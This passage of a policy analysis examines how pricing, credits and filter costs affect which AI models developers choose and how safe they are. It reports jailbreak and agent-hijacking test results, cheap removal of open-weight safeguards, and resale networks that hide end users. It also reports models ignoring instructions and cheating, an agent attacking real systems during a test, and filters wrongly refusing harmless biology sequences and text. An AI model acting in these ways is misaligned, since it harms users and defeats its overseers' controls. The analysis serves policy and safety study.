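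Cloud credits thus probably have the more lasting effect, but they have little to do with the choice of model. Google's cloud also sells Anthropic's models, so a startup can change models there without moving its data. A cloud company that wants its credits to have a lasting effect on safety would do better to tie them to settings that apply to every model on its platform, such as logging.

### Lock-in or satisfaction

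Developers may stay with a company's models because they are locked in or because they think those models are the best for their work. Anthropic long had the most used programming model on OpenRouter, and the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5 soon after each release. Either explanation could fit this pattern, but Demirer and colleagues report that the preference for Claude lasted until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, so at least some of those developers were able to switch.

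In June 2026, Flo Crivello, founder of the email-assistant startup Lindy, announced that the company had moved all its traffic from Anthropic to a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. He said that Anthropic had become Lindy's largest expense, ahead of the payroll for more than two dozen employees. One company is weak evidence, but it shows that a startup can switch away from a model it used heavily early on.

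Lindy's size probably made the move easier. As Zhang and colleagues note, only heavy users quickly recover the cost of testing a new model and adapting their software to it. Suppose switching costs $10,000 in engineering time. The customer-support company would save $4,440 a month by moving from Astra to a model priced like Sol, and would recover that cost in a little over two months. A company with a hundredth of the requests would save $44 a month and need almost 19 years. Lock-in should therefore be strongest among small users. A credit might have a lasting effect on many companies but on a much smaller share of all tokens.

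A lab could use its own records to measure whether free credits lock developers in. Anthropic's October program admits companies up to five years old, and older ones only if they have raised money recently. Companies without recent funding therefore lose eligibility once they pass five years, but those just under and just over that limit should otherwise be similar. If the younger group still used Claude more a year after its credits ended, the credits probably caused the difference.

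That comparison would not separate lock-in from satisfaction, because developers may have learned that they like Claude by using the credit. The release of a clearly better or cheaper rival would help distinguish the two. Developers who had stayed because they liked Claude should then leave at about the same rate in both groups, while locked-in developers should leave more slowly. Anthropic cannot see what its customers buy elsewhere, but it can see when their use of Claude falls.

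At first, a sponsor who cares only about safety has no reason to mind whether developers stay with the favored model because they are satisfied or because they are locked in. But if another model later became safer, satisfied developers might switch to it if it also worked better, while locked-in developers would stay on the less safe model because of the credit.

### What regulators concluded about cloud credits

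In its final decision of July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that competition in cloud services was not working well. Microsoft and Amazon each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic computing and storage, and Google had 5 to 10 percent. The CMA did not count credits among the causes. It said that credits could hurt smaller providers unable to match those of the three large ones, but that they were not harming competition at the time. They could do so in future, it said, if their value grew or their scope changed.

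The CMA's provisional report, *Cloud infrastructure services* (2025), discusses credits in its chapter on what keeps new providers out of the market, but doesn't mention them in the chapter headings on what keeps customers from switching. Its finding on credits therefore addresses a narrower question than whether they lock customers in, and doesn't show that customers leave freely when their credits end.

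Since then, Anthropic's credit offer to Y Combinator startups has grown, rising almost seventeenfold in 2026, though Anthropic is an AI lab and the CMA was looking at cloud companies. The inquiry had recommended further investigations of Microsoft and Amazon, which could have led to binding rules for their cloud businesses. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* reports that on March 31, 2026 the CMA decided not to open them for now. It chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead.

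Meyers and Bourreau (2025) are less concerned about discounts in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels. They recommend that authorities keep watching whether discounts on AI computing lock customers in, but add that discounts often indicate a lively market and help innovative customers. They also suggest that the industry find a way for users to move their usage history from one AI model to another, which would make it easier to leave when a credit ends. Amazon and Microsoft, which both give large credits, were among the CERRE members that supported the project, although Meyers and Bourreau state that the views are their own.

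France's law of May 21, 2024 on securing and regulating the digital space lets cloud companies give business customers credits only for a limited time and forbids them to demand exclusivity in return. The government sets the limit for each kind of credit by decree, up to one year including renewals. The law would probably allow credits that require customers to keep a filter on, because that is not a demand for exclusivity. It is less clear whether a lab's credits for its own models count as cloud credits.

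### Resale and fake accounts

People can try to resell the free credits that companies give away. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a network of businesses that sell cheap access to other companies' models. Account farms open accounts in bulk, other firms supply phone numbers to pass the sign-up checks, and identity brokers create false credentials. Some sellers pool the free credits that Anthropic gives to API accounts, and others resell subscribers' unused capacity. Customers' requests pass through an intermediary's server and reach the lab from accounts that look legitimate.

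Resellers can make large profits. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by 凤凰网科技, a $200 monthly Claude subscription can provide as much use as $8,000 would buy through the API, and a $200 ChatGPT subscription as much as $14,000. A reseller that used the whole Claude allowance and charged a tenth of the API price would take in $800 after paying $200 for the subscription.

None of these cases involves a startup program, and there seem to be no public reports of fraud against one. Y Combinator's selection process probably protects the largest credits, since a fake company would have to get through it. A company's age is much easier to fake, but a $1,000 credit is less worth stealing. A government or lab that gave large credits to thousands of ordinary developers would have neither strict selection nor small credits to deter fraud.

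Resale would especially undermine a safety credit, because an intermediary can leave the filter on and collect the credit while hiding who is sending the requests. If one of its customers attempts a cyberattack, the lab sees only the intermediary's account. If the lab closes that account, the customer can continue through another. The credit program could therefore subsidize anonymous access unless it checked who the end users were as well as which settings were on.

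### Requiring safeguards in return for credits

The reported conditions for the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google startup offers concern shares, accelerator membership, and the company's age or funding. No published account mentions a requirement to switch on a safeguard. Labs give some credits for a specific purpose, such as defensive security work, so restricting what a credit can pay for is practical.

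Developers would have a much stronger incentive to meet a condition attached to a large credit than one attached to an ordinary discount. If the customer-support company got 10 percent off its bill for keeping a filter on, switching the filter off would cost it $592 a month. That would rise to $5,920 a month if the company instead got a credit covering its whole bill.

Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 2 percent of the company's requests. If the credit does not cover unfiltered requests, the company can send those 2 percent without the filter and pay about $118 a month for them. The other 98 percent stay filtered, which may be a good result if the blocked requests are harmless. But a company with harmful requests could also pay to send them unfiltered. Making the whole credit depend on the filter would close that loophole, but it would also push companies to send wrongly blocked requests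 to another lab.

The condition would also cost little for a lab that already gives credits. A new safety discount pays every developer who would have kept the filter on anyway, but a lab with a credit program is already paying those developers. Its main added cost is losing startups that refuse the condition. A government starting a new program would have to take on the cost of paying developers who would have kept the filter on anyway.

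The number of startups that refuse depends on what other labs offer. If Anthropic required a filter and OpenAI offered the same $500,000 without one, a startup could take both credits and send its filtered work to Claude and the rest to GPT. Anthropic's condition would then move the riskier requests to GPT without making them safer. The labs could avoid this by adopting the same condition, but an agreement between competitors on terms of sale raises legal problems.

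Startups that depend on credits also can't easily object to a lab's terms. Some founders told the Journal that the offers let them put off raising money, so losing a credit could leave them immediately short of cash. A lab could use this dependence to demand things that mainly benefit itself, such as access to the startup's data, and call them safeguards. To limit this risk, the lab could publish a short list of required settings when it grants the credit and promise not to add to the list before the credit expires.

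## Cheap Chinese open-weight models in American companies

Airbnb's assistant for guests and hosts runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied on Qwen over American alternatives because it was "fast and cheap". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China quoted the remark in a letter to him in April 2026, when they began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. If the committees are right that these models have weaker safeguards, low prices are leading developers to choose less safe models.

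### What the companies use, and why

Airbnb told the committees that it runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an article by the news agency IANS about the committees' November report. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

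Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. According to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models*, the company said that Composer 2 matched leading American systems at a lower cost, and only later disclosed that it was built on Kimi. An independent developer had already identified Kimi as the base model.

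Companies also had reasons other than price to use these models. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes the chairmen's letter to DoorDash, in which they recognized that companies may want competitive ability, more customization and less reliance on a few proprietary suppliers. Anysphere, for example, was able to customize Kimi's weights to make its own product, Composer 2. No discount on a closed model would have let it do that, because the lab keeps the weights.

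For Airbnb's kind of work, price probably matters more. Suppose each of its 330,000 daily exchanges and summaries cost as much as the customer-support request described earlier, 1.48 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol. The bill would be $4,884 a day. A model 90 percent cheaper would cut it to $488 and save about $1.6 million a year. A 10 percent discount on Sol for using a filter would close only a ninth of that gap.

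*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as saying that companies "as always" ignore safety when a product is cheaper at the start. Airbnb is a less clear example of this, because running Qwen on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The committees also picked the three companies as illustrations, so the cases are weak evidence of how carefully other companies choose.

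### How far a 90 percent price gap goes

Closed models accounted for most use on OpenRouter in 2025, even though open-weight models of similar measured ability were about 90 percent cheaper. Demirer and colleagues infer that open and closed models differ in ways that ability tests don't measure. They also found that how capable a model needs to be depends on the job. Programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while much weaker models dominated translation and role-play. A company summarizing support calls may see no benefit from a better model, and would then have little reason to turn down a 90 percent saving.

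The phrase "similar measured ability" also depends on who does the measuring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese lab Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in June 2026. These are some of the scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
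|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing reported software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Building attacks on known software flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 scores about as well as Opus on the science questions at a fraction of the price, but it scores almost a third lower on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private so that labs cannot train on it. Some of the 90 percent price gap may therefore be a fair discount for lower ability that public tests don't detect.

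Comparing prices per token can also be misleading, because models need different numbers of tokens to finish the same task. In September 2025, NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, compared the cost of reaching similar performance on 13 tests. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. This finding and that of Demirer and colleagues can both be right, because NIST's figure is for a single American model, while Demirer and colleagues averaged over many. But it does show that developers in 2025 could sometimes save money without choosing a Chinese model.

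Use of Chinese models seems to have grown a great deal since. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October 2026 were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the House report's figure that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. Pritchard (2026), in *Chinese AI Models*, puts Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens at 46 percent.

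None of these figures measures use across the whole economy. Download counts don't measure how often companies run a model. Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to any Chinese lab, so spending figures would omit them, and data from a marketplace like OpenRouter doesn't include models that companies run on their own servers. The 46 percent figure is the least reliable of the three, because it is hard to see how anyone could count those tokens.

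Still, the direction is clear enough, and a lower price is unlikely to be the main reason, because the price gap was already about 90 percent in 2025. The models' ability changed more visibly. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only six months earlier. Developers may first rule out models that aren't good enough for the job, then compare prices among the rest. If so, a safety discount would do little to draw them to a model that isn't good enough, and a small discount would do little to draw them to a closed model when a good enough open-weight model costs a tenth as much.

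### Resistance to misuse

The committees' letter to Airbnb cites a 2025 CAISI evaluation in which testers made plainly malicious requests using common jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of these requests, and comparable American models complied with 8 percent. The networking company Cisco reported that its attacks on R1 succeeded every time.

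Newer Chinese models do better on this kind of test. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks where it acted as an agent building a working attack step by step and CAISI didn't say that the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

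Its successor, GLM-5.3, is more capable, and its safeguards look weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers chose the techniques and work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. The gap is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but an independent test would be better evidence.

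CAISI has no product to sell, but it tested the American models as their labs sell them, with filters running outside the model, and the Chinese models as bare weights with no filter added. That is the right comparison for a developer choosing between running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and renting Claude. It does not show which model is safer without the filters, or how GLM-5.2 behaves on a host that adds its own. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API or other hosts could give different results.

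### Hijacking and disobedience

Agent hijacking may be a bigger worry for a company like Airbnb than malicious customers asking for cyberattacks. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. NIST found in 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In NIST's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

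GLM-5.2 did far better less than a year later. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. It then used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. A buyer who judged all Chinese models by the DeepSeek result would have been wrong about GLM-5.2. In July 2026, the security company F5 also found large differences among Chinese open-weight models on an index that covers both jailbreaks and hidden instructions.

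A model can also misbehave without an attacker. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) calls this cheating in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular's finding is poor evidence that American models behave better, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a test.

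### Censorship and national security

Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values", and the committees cite federal tests in which leading Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions far more often than American models did. This defect is separate from weak safeguards, because a model could refuse every question about weapons and still give a false account of Chinese history.

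Censorship may also affect nonpolitical work. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's model wrote insecure code more often when a prompt contained terms that are politically sensitive in China. The committees told Airbnb that Qwen must have "identical structural vulnerabilities" because Alibaba is subject to the same rules, but that is a guess, and testing Qwen on the same prompts would settle it. The answer matters more for a coding tool such as Cursor than for a summary of a customer complaint.

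Chinese models also raise national security concerns. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, so a company that sends requests to a Chinese lab's API risks exposing its customers' data. Running the weights in the United States removes most of that risk, but the company would still depend on the lab for new models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes in the November report that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep using weights it had already downloaded but might not get the next version.

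The committees also accuse Chinese labs of using fake accounts to collect answers from American models and training their own models on those answers. They found that a Chinese military cyber training facility had ordered software built on DeepSeek. These may be good reasons for a government to object to Chinese models, but a safety score would not measure them, and factoring them into a discount for safer models would turn the discount into a trade policy.

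### Whether cheaper models are less safe at the same ability

Comparing GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to answering this. CAISI found that the two had similar ability at cyberattacks. But GLM-5.2, the cheaper model, had weaker safeguards. It was more likely to answer dangerous biology questions than any of the American models in CAISI's safeguard tests, including Opus 4.6.

But price may not be the reason for GLM-5.2's weaker refusals. The model is also Chinese and open-weight, and comparing two models cannot separate the effects of price, origin and open weights. Testing American open-weight models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron or Meta's Muse Glimmer, could help. If they refused dangerous requests about as often as closed American models of the same ability, neither a low price nor open weights could be the cause. Nobody seems to have made that comparison at matched ability and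 price.

A model's price and its safety may be connected, because filters and monitoring cost money to run, and a lab that gives its weights away earns nothing from most of the companies that use them and cannot watch what they do. But the lab pays only once to train a model to refuse, however many people download it, so a cheap model could still refuse well. GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking suggests that this is possible. A high price doesn't guarantee good behavior either, since the earlier tests of Gemini and Claude showed that expensive models vary too.

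### Leakage to models that no seller can monitor

If a lab charges extra for using its closed model without a filter, some developers will turn the filter on, some will pay, and others may download an open-weight model instead. Economists call this leakage, when a rule or charge pushes an activity to a place the rule or charge doesn't reach. The lab can then no longer record what those developers do or close their accounts.

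A small example shows when a surcharge does more harm than good. Suppose 100 developers use a closed model without its filter, and each causes 3 units of expected harm. Each would cause 1 unit with the filter on, or 5 units on an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

harm before the surcharge = 100 × 3 = 300

harm after it = (filter on × 1) + (moved to open weights × 5) + (still unfiltered × 3)

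If 30 developers turn the filter on and 10 leave, harm falls to 30 + 50 + 180 = 260. If 30 turn it on and 30 leave, harm is 30 + 150 + 120 = 300, the same as without the surcharge. With these numbers, the surcharge helps only if more developers turn on the filter than leave.

Lisk's estimates, described earlier, suggest that few developers would leave. But his data end in February 2026, months before Chinese models took the top three places on OpenRouter. His estimates also average over all tokens, so we can learn little from them about the few developers with harmful plans. These developers have the strongest reason to avoid both the filter and the lab's monitoring, so they may leave first. In the example, one of them could cause more harm than the other 99 developers together.

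Open-weight models also make it cheap to remove the safeguards that remain. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report puts the cost of cutting GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent at $4,400, a trivial amount for a criminal group. The customer-support company that spends $5,920 a month on Astra would pay more than $4,400 in four months of a 20 percent surcharge. But few support companies would want to remove a model's refusals, and they would still need servers to run it on.

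Chinese open-weight models are also getting better. CAISI scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32 percent on ExploitBench in July 2026, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2, released the month before, and 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The committees point to a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the fall of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attacker could have done this whether or not American companies like Airbnb and DoorDash chose Chinese models. A discount on Claude or GPT would not have changed much either, because someone planning to break into a bank's systems does not want a monitored model, whatever its price.

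The availability of open-weight models limits what pricing can achieve. Discounts and surcharges can influence ordinary companies that want to save money, and for them the main danger is probably an accident or a hijacking. People who intend harm can already use open-weight models. A lab that judged its surcharge by the drop in dangerous use on its own servers would count it as a success when these people moved to open-weight models.

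Some of what leaks is also useful. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help contain an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help people defend their systems. A surcharge on unfiltered security work would fall on defenders too, unless the lab exempted those it had vetted.

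### Safeguards that hosts and tools can add

Companies that move to open weights can still have safeguards. Most rent servers or buy access from a host, and either the company or the host can put a filter in front of the model, log requests and block abusive users. CAISI measured part of the American models' advantage with such filters in place. A host that ran similar filters with GLM-5.2 might close some of the gap, but how much is unknown because CAISI did not test that combination.

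The company that builds the product can do more, by requiring a person's approval for risky actions. Airbnb could let its assistant read a booking but require an employee to approve a refund, so that a hijacked assistant could not give money away. A coding tool can ask the user before it runs a command. These limits work with any model, and they may matter more against hijacking than the choice between Qwen and Claude.

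Somebody has to want these safeguards for them to be added. F5 points out that a company that runs a model locally has to secure it itself, while with a closed model it would pay the lab to do much of that work. Hosts have little incentive to do it instead. OpenRouter's software favors cheap hosts, so a host that raised its price by 10 percent to pay for a filter would lose about 17 percent of its weight in the routing. Developers who wanted no filter could pick another host of the same model.

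Subsidizing safety filters could work better here than discounting closed models. A government could pay hosts for each request that passes through an approved filter, whichever model answers it. Airbnb could keep using Qwen, and nobody would have to rank models by safety. Paying for a filter would also cost far less than discounting closed models enough to close a 90 percent price gap. The subsidy would not reach people who run models on their own machines, and hosts might install the weakest filter that qualified, so somebody would have to test the filters periodically.

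### The committees' recommendations and the case against them

The two chairmen, both Republicans, made 12 recommendations. They want the government to support American open-weight models and evaluate Chinese ones systematically. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for exceptions. Airbnb's support assistant would remain legal under these restrictions. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

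The committees' main argument is a comparison with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose cheap telephone equipment spread through small American networks. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. They think AI could be worse, because a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into other products until nobody knows where it came from.

The companies' own evidence suggests that replacing a Chinese model is much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of radio towers. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. However, DoorDash has skilled engineers and a good record of what it runs, and a small company that bought its software from someone else might have neither.

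A harder problem is that the recommendations sort models by country of origin. An American open-weight model would end the dependence on China and the censorship, but anyone could strip its safeguards just as cheaply. CAISI notes that people who run open weights themselves can get around the safeguards, and it makes no exception by country. If the government helped American labs match GLM-5.3 and release the weights, it would be paying for a second model that criminals could use. It could reduce this risk by supporting only models below some level of dangerous ability, but those might not be good enough to win customers back from China.

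Restrictions would also burden companies. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says companies should not have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. A ban would force that choice on federal contractors until a good American open-weight model exists. The highest-placed American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models. Contractors would probably switch to closed models from a few large labs. Those models may be safer against misuse, but contractors would then depend on those labs' prices.

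In November 2026, the Trump administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. Reuters describes it as a way to discourage their use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. The harm to a company's reputation would act like a small surcharge on using these models. Like the bans, the requirement would depend on a model's origin, so a company would have to disclose that it ran Qwen behind good filters, but not that it ran an American model with its refusals removed.

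The bill of materials is the easiest proposal to defend. Cursor's customers could not have weighed Kimi's safety against its price, because Anysphere had not told them that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Anyone administering a discount or surcharge that depended on the model would also need to know which model was running.

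## What safety filters cost, and free tokens for shared data

Tying a discount to a setting avoids having to decide which model is safest, and safety filters are the obvious setting to start with. Some filters are free, while others cost more than the model they protect. Labs already give developers free tokens for changing a different setting, which lets the lab keep their traffic and train on it. Those offers are the closest existing example of a configuration discount.

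### What sellers charge for filters

OpenAI's moderation service is free, but developers have to request it. They send text or an image, and a classifier returns scores for categories such as violence, self-harm and advice on committing crimes. They can also get the scores along with a model's answer by adding one setting to the request. The service never blocks anything. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, so their own software has to show or withhold the answer.

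Microsoft turns on Azure's main content filters by default for every customer. They check prompts and answers for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and block anything of medium severity or worse, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which mentions no separate charge. Any customer can loosen them to block only high-severity content, but turning them off requires Microsoft's approval. As of December 2025, only "managed customers" could apply for that approval, and Microsoft was accepting no new managed customers. Jailbreak detection is also on by default, though any customer can turn it off. Detection of hijacking attempts hidden in documents is off by default.

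Microsoft also rewards customers for using some of these settings. It promises to defend them against certain copyright claims, in some cases only if they leave particular filters on. The filters make a claim less likely, which offsets part of Microsoft's cost of offering the protection.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells filters separately on Bedrock, its service for renting models, and all of them are optional. AWS's price list, *Amazon Bedrock*, lists the main content filter at 15 cents per 1,000 text units, where a unit is up to 1,000 characters. Blocking topics that the developer names costs another 15 cents, and finding personal information costs 10. Lists of banned words are free. A newer API offers the content filter for 7 cents and detection of attacks on the prompt, which the older filter includes, for 8 cents, so developers who want both still pay 15 cents.

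AWS cut these prices in December 2024, by 80 percent for the content filter and 85 percent for the topic filter (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). The cuts imply earlier prices of 75 cents and $1. Figures on how many customers used the filters before and after the cuts would be the best available evidence on whether developers add them when safeguards get cheaper, but AWS does not seem to have published any.

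Developers can also run a filter themselves, using open-weight models for classifying content such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. These are free to download, but the developer has to install them and pay for a computer to run them. Bedrock hosts the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard and charges 7 cents per million input tokens and 20 cents per million output tokens.

### The same charge on a cheap model and an expensive one

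Consider an application that uses one billion tokens a month, 800 million of input and 200 million of output, with no caching. On Bedrock, GPT-5.6 Sol costs exactly 25 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna:

Luna: 800 × $0.22 + 200 × $1.32 = $440

Sol: 800 × $5.50 + 200 × $33.00 = $11,000

An English token averages about four characters, so a billion tokens come to four billion characters, or four million text units. At $0.15 per 1,000 text units, the older content filter costs $600 a month with either model.

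| Filter | Monthly charge | Share of the Luna bill | Share of the Sol bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B on Bedrock | $70, plus its instructions and output | 16% | 0.6% |
| Bedrock content filter without attack detection | $280 | 64% | 2.5% |
| Bedrock content filter with attack detection | $600 | 136% | 5.5% |
| The same filter before December 2024 | $3,000 | 682% | 27% |

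The charge depends on how much text the filter reads, not on which model wrote it. It more than doubles the cost of running the application on Luna but adds only about 5 percent on Sol. The imbalance is worse with a small open-weight model such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which would process the same billion tokens for $96, less than a sixth of the cost of filtering them. Open-weight models arguably need a separate filter most, since no lab screens their traffic, but a filter also looks most expensive relative to the cost of running them.

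Actual charges could differ considerably. AWS rounds each text up to a whole unit, so checking a 200-character message costs as much as checking a 1,000-character one. A developer who checked only the model's output would pay $120 instead of $600.

A percentage discount on the model would be a poor way to pay for the filter. A 10% discount would save the developer $44 on Luna, which is $556 less than the filter costs, and $1,100 on Sol, which is nearly twice the filter's cost. Making the filter free would cover the cost on both models, and the sponsor would pay at most $600 a month for this application.

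### Why built-in filters have become cheap to run

Labs do not bill separately for the filters built into their own models, but running the filters still takes computing power. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, raised computing costs by 23.7 percent. The version it described in January 2026 adds about 1 percent, according to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

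Most of the saving comes from not using the expensive classifier on everything. In an intermediate version that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10 percent of them to a larger one that cost three times as much to run. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is:

1 × ⅓ + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

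The pair therefore uses less than half as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier can flag text readily without annoying users, because a false alarm only leads to a second check. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute.

A probe also costs less to run on a smaller model, while AWS's charge per text unit stays the same. But the second classifier is a separate program with its own cost. Anthropic's 1 percent figure is for Claude Opus 4, an expensive model, so the same filter would probably add more than 1 percent to the cost of a cheap one.

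At this level of overhead, a lab has little financial reason to charge for a filter or to offer developers a discount for going without one. One percent of the Sol bill is $110 a month. A filter's more serious drawbacks fall on the developer and its users.

### Delay and wrongly refused requests

Safety filters can delay responses. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 took 0.42 seconds on average, while the model took 2.05 seconds to write its answer. Running the two one after the other would make users wait about 20 percent longer. A filter that checked facts by searching the web took 16 seconds, which few people would put up with in a chat.

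Many applications hide the wait by showing an answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the answer is complete, so a developer who uses them must either hold back the whole answer or show users text that the classifier hasn't checked.

Wrong refusals can cost more than the filter itself. Anthropic's first classifiers refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests, and the new system refuses 0.05 percent. A company that sends 100,000 harmless requests a month would get 380 wrong refusals with the old system and 50 with the new one. If each took $5 of an employee's time to sort out, the monthly cost would be $1,900 or $250. Fable 5's filters also cover cybersecurity and are triggered more often. Anthropic said at launch that they sent work to a weaker model in under 5 percent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change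 AI Security*, though one session can contain many requests.

These averages hide large differences between developers. A company that answers questions about hotel bookings may never set off a filter for biological weapons, but a biology company could do so all day. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences:

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
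|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus and only slightly more toxins. Some of these refusals may come from the models' training rather than a filter, but either way the company doesn't get the work done. A 10 percent discount would not persuade it to keep a safeguard that blocks a third of its harmless requests. It might switch to Haiku, which is less capable but refused none of the harmless sequences and none of the toxins.

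Filters also block harmless text. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer describes telling a French chatbot to ask new users whether they preferred formal or informal address. Azure's filter labeled the text as sexual content of medium severity and blocked it. The developer's quickest fix would be to block only high-severity content, which would also let through real sexual content of medium severity.

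Free filters can be the least accurate. In Jin and colleagues' test, 41 percent of the messages that Llama Guard 3 labeled unsafe were harmless, and it missed 46 percent of the messages that were unsafe. A subsidy for each filtered request should therefore require the filter to meet a set accuracy on the kind of text the application handles.

### Free tokens for shared traffic

In December 2024 OpenAI began giving free tokens to organizations that share their API traffic. According to OpenAI's *Good News! Extended*, the offer was due to end in April 2025, but OpenAI extended it indefinitely and promised 30 days' notice before closing it.

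OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* lists the terms as of September 2026. Eligible organizations in the higher usage tiers get up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and up to 10 million on smaller ones, including Terra and Luna. Organizations in the two lowest tiers get a quarter as much. The offer excludes fine-tuned models and tool use. Enterprise customers and customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and answers OpenAI does not store, cannot join. Other organizations must check their account settings to see whether they qualify, because the terms do not list the criteria.

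The tokens can be worth a fair amount to a small company. At the list prices of August 2026, with four input tokens for every output token, the full daily allowance comes to:

Sol: 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $30 = $10

Terra: 8 × $2 + 2 × $12 = $40

That is $50 a day, or about $1,500 a month. An organization using Luna instead of Terra would get about $420 worth. The lowest tiers get a quarter of these amounts. At the 73 percent gross margin that Zhang and colleagues estimated, $1,500 of tokens would cost OpenAI about $400 to provide.

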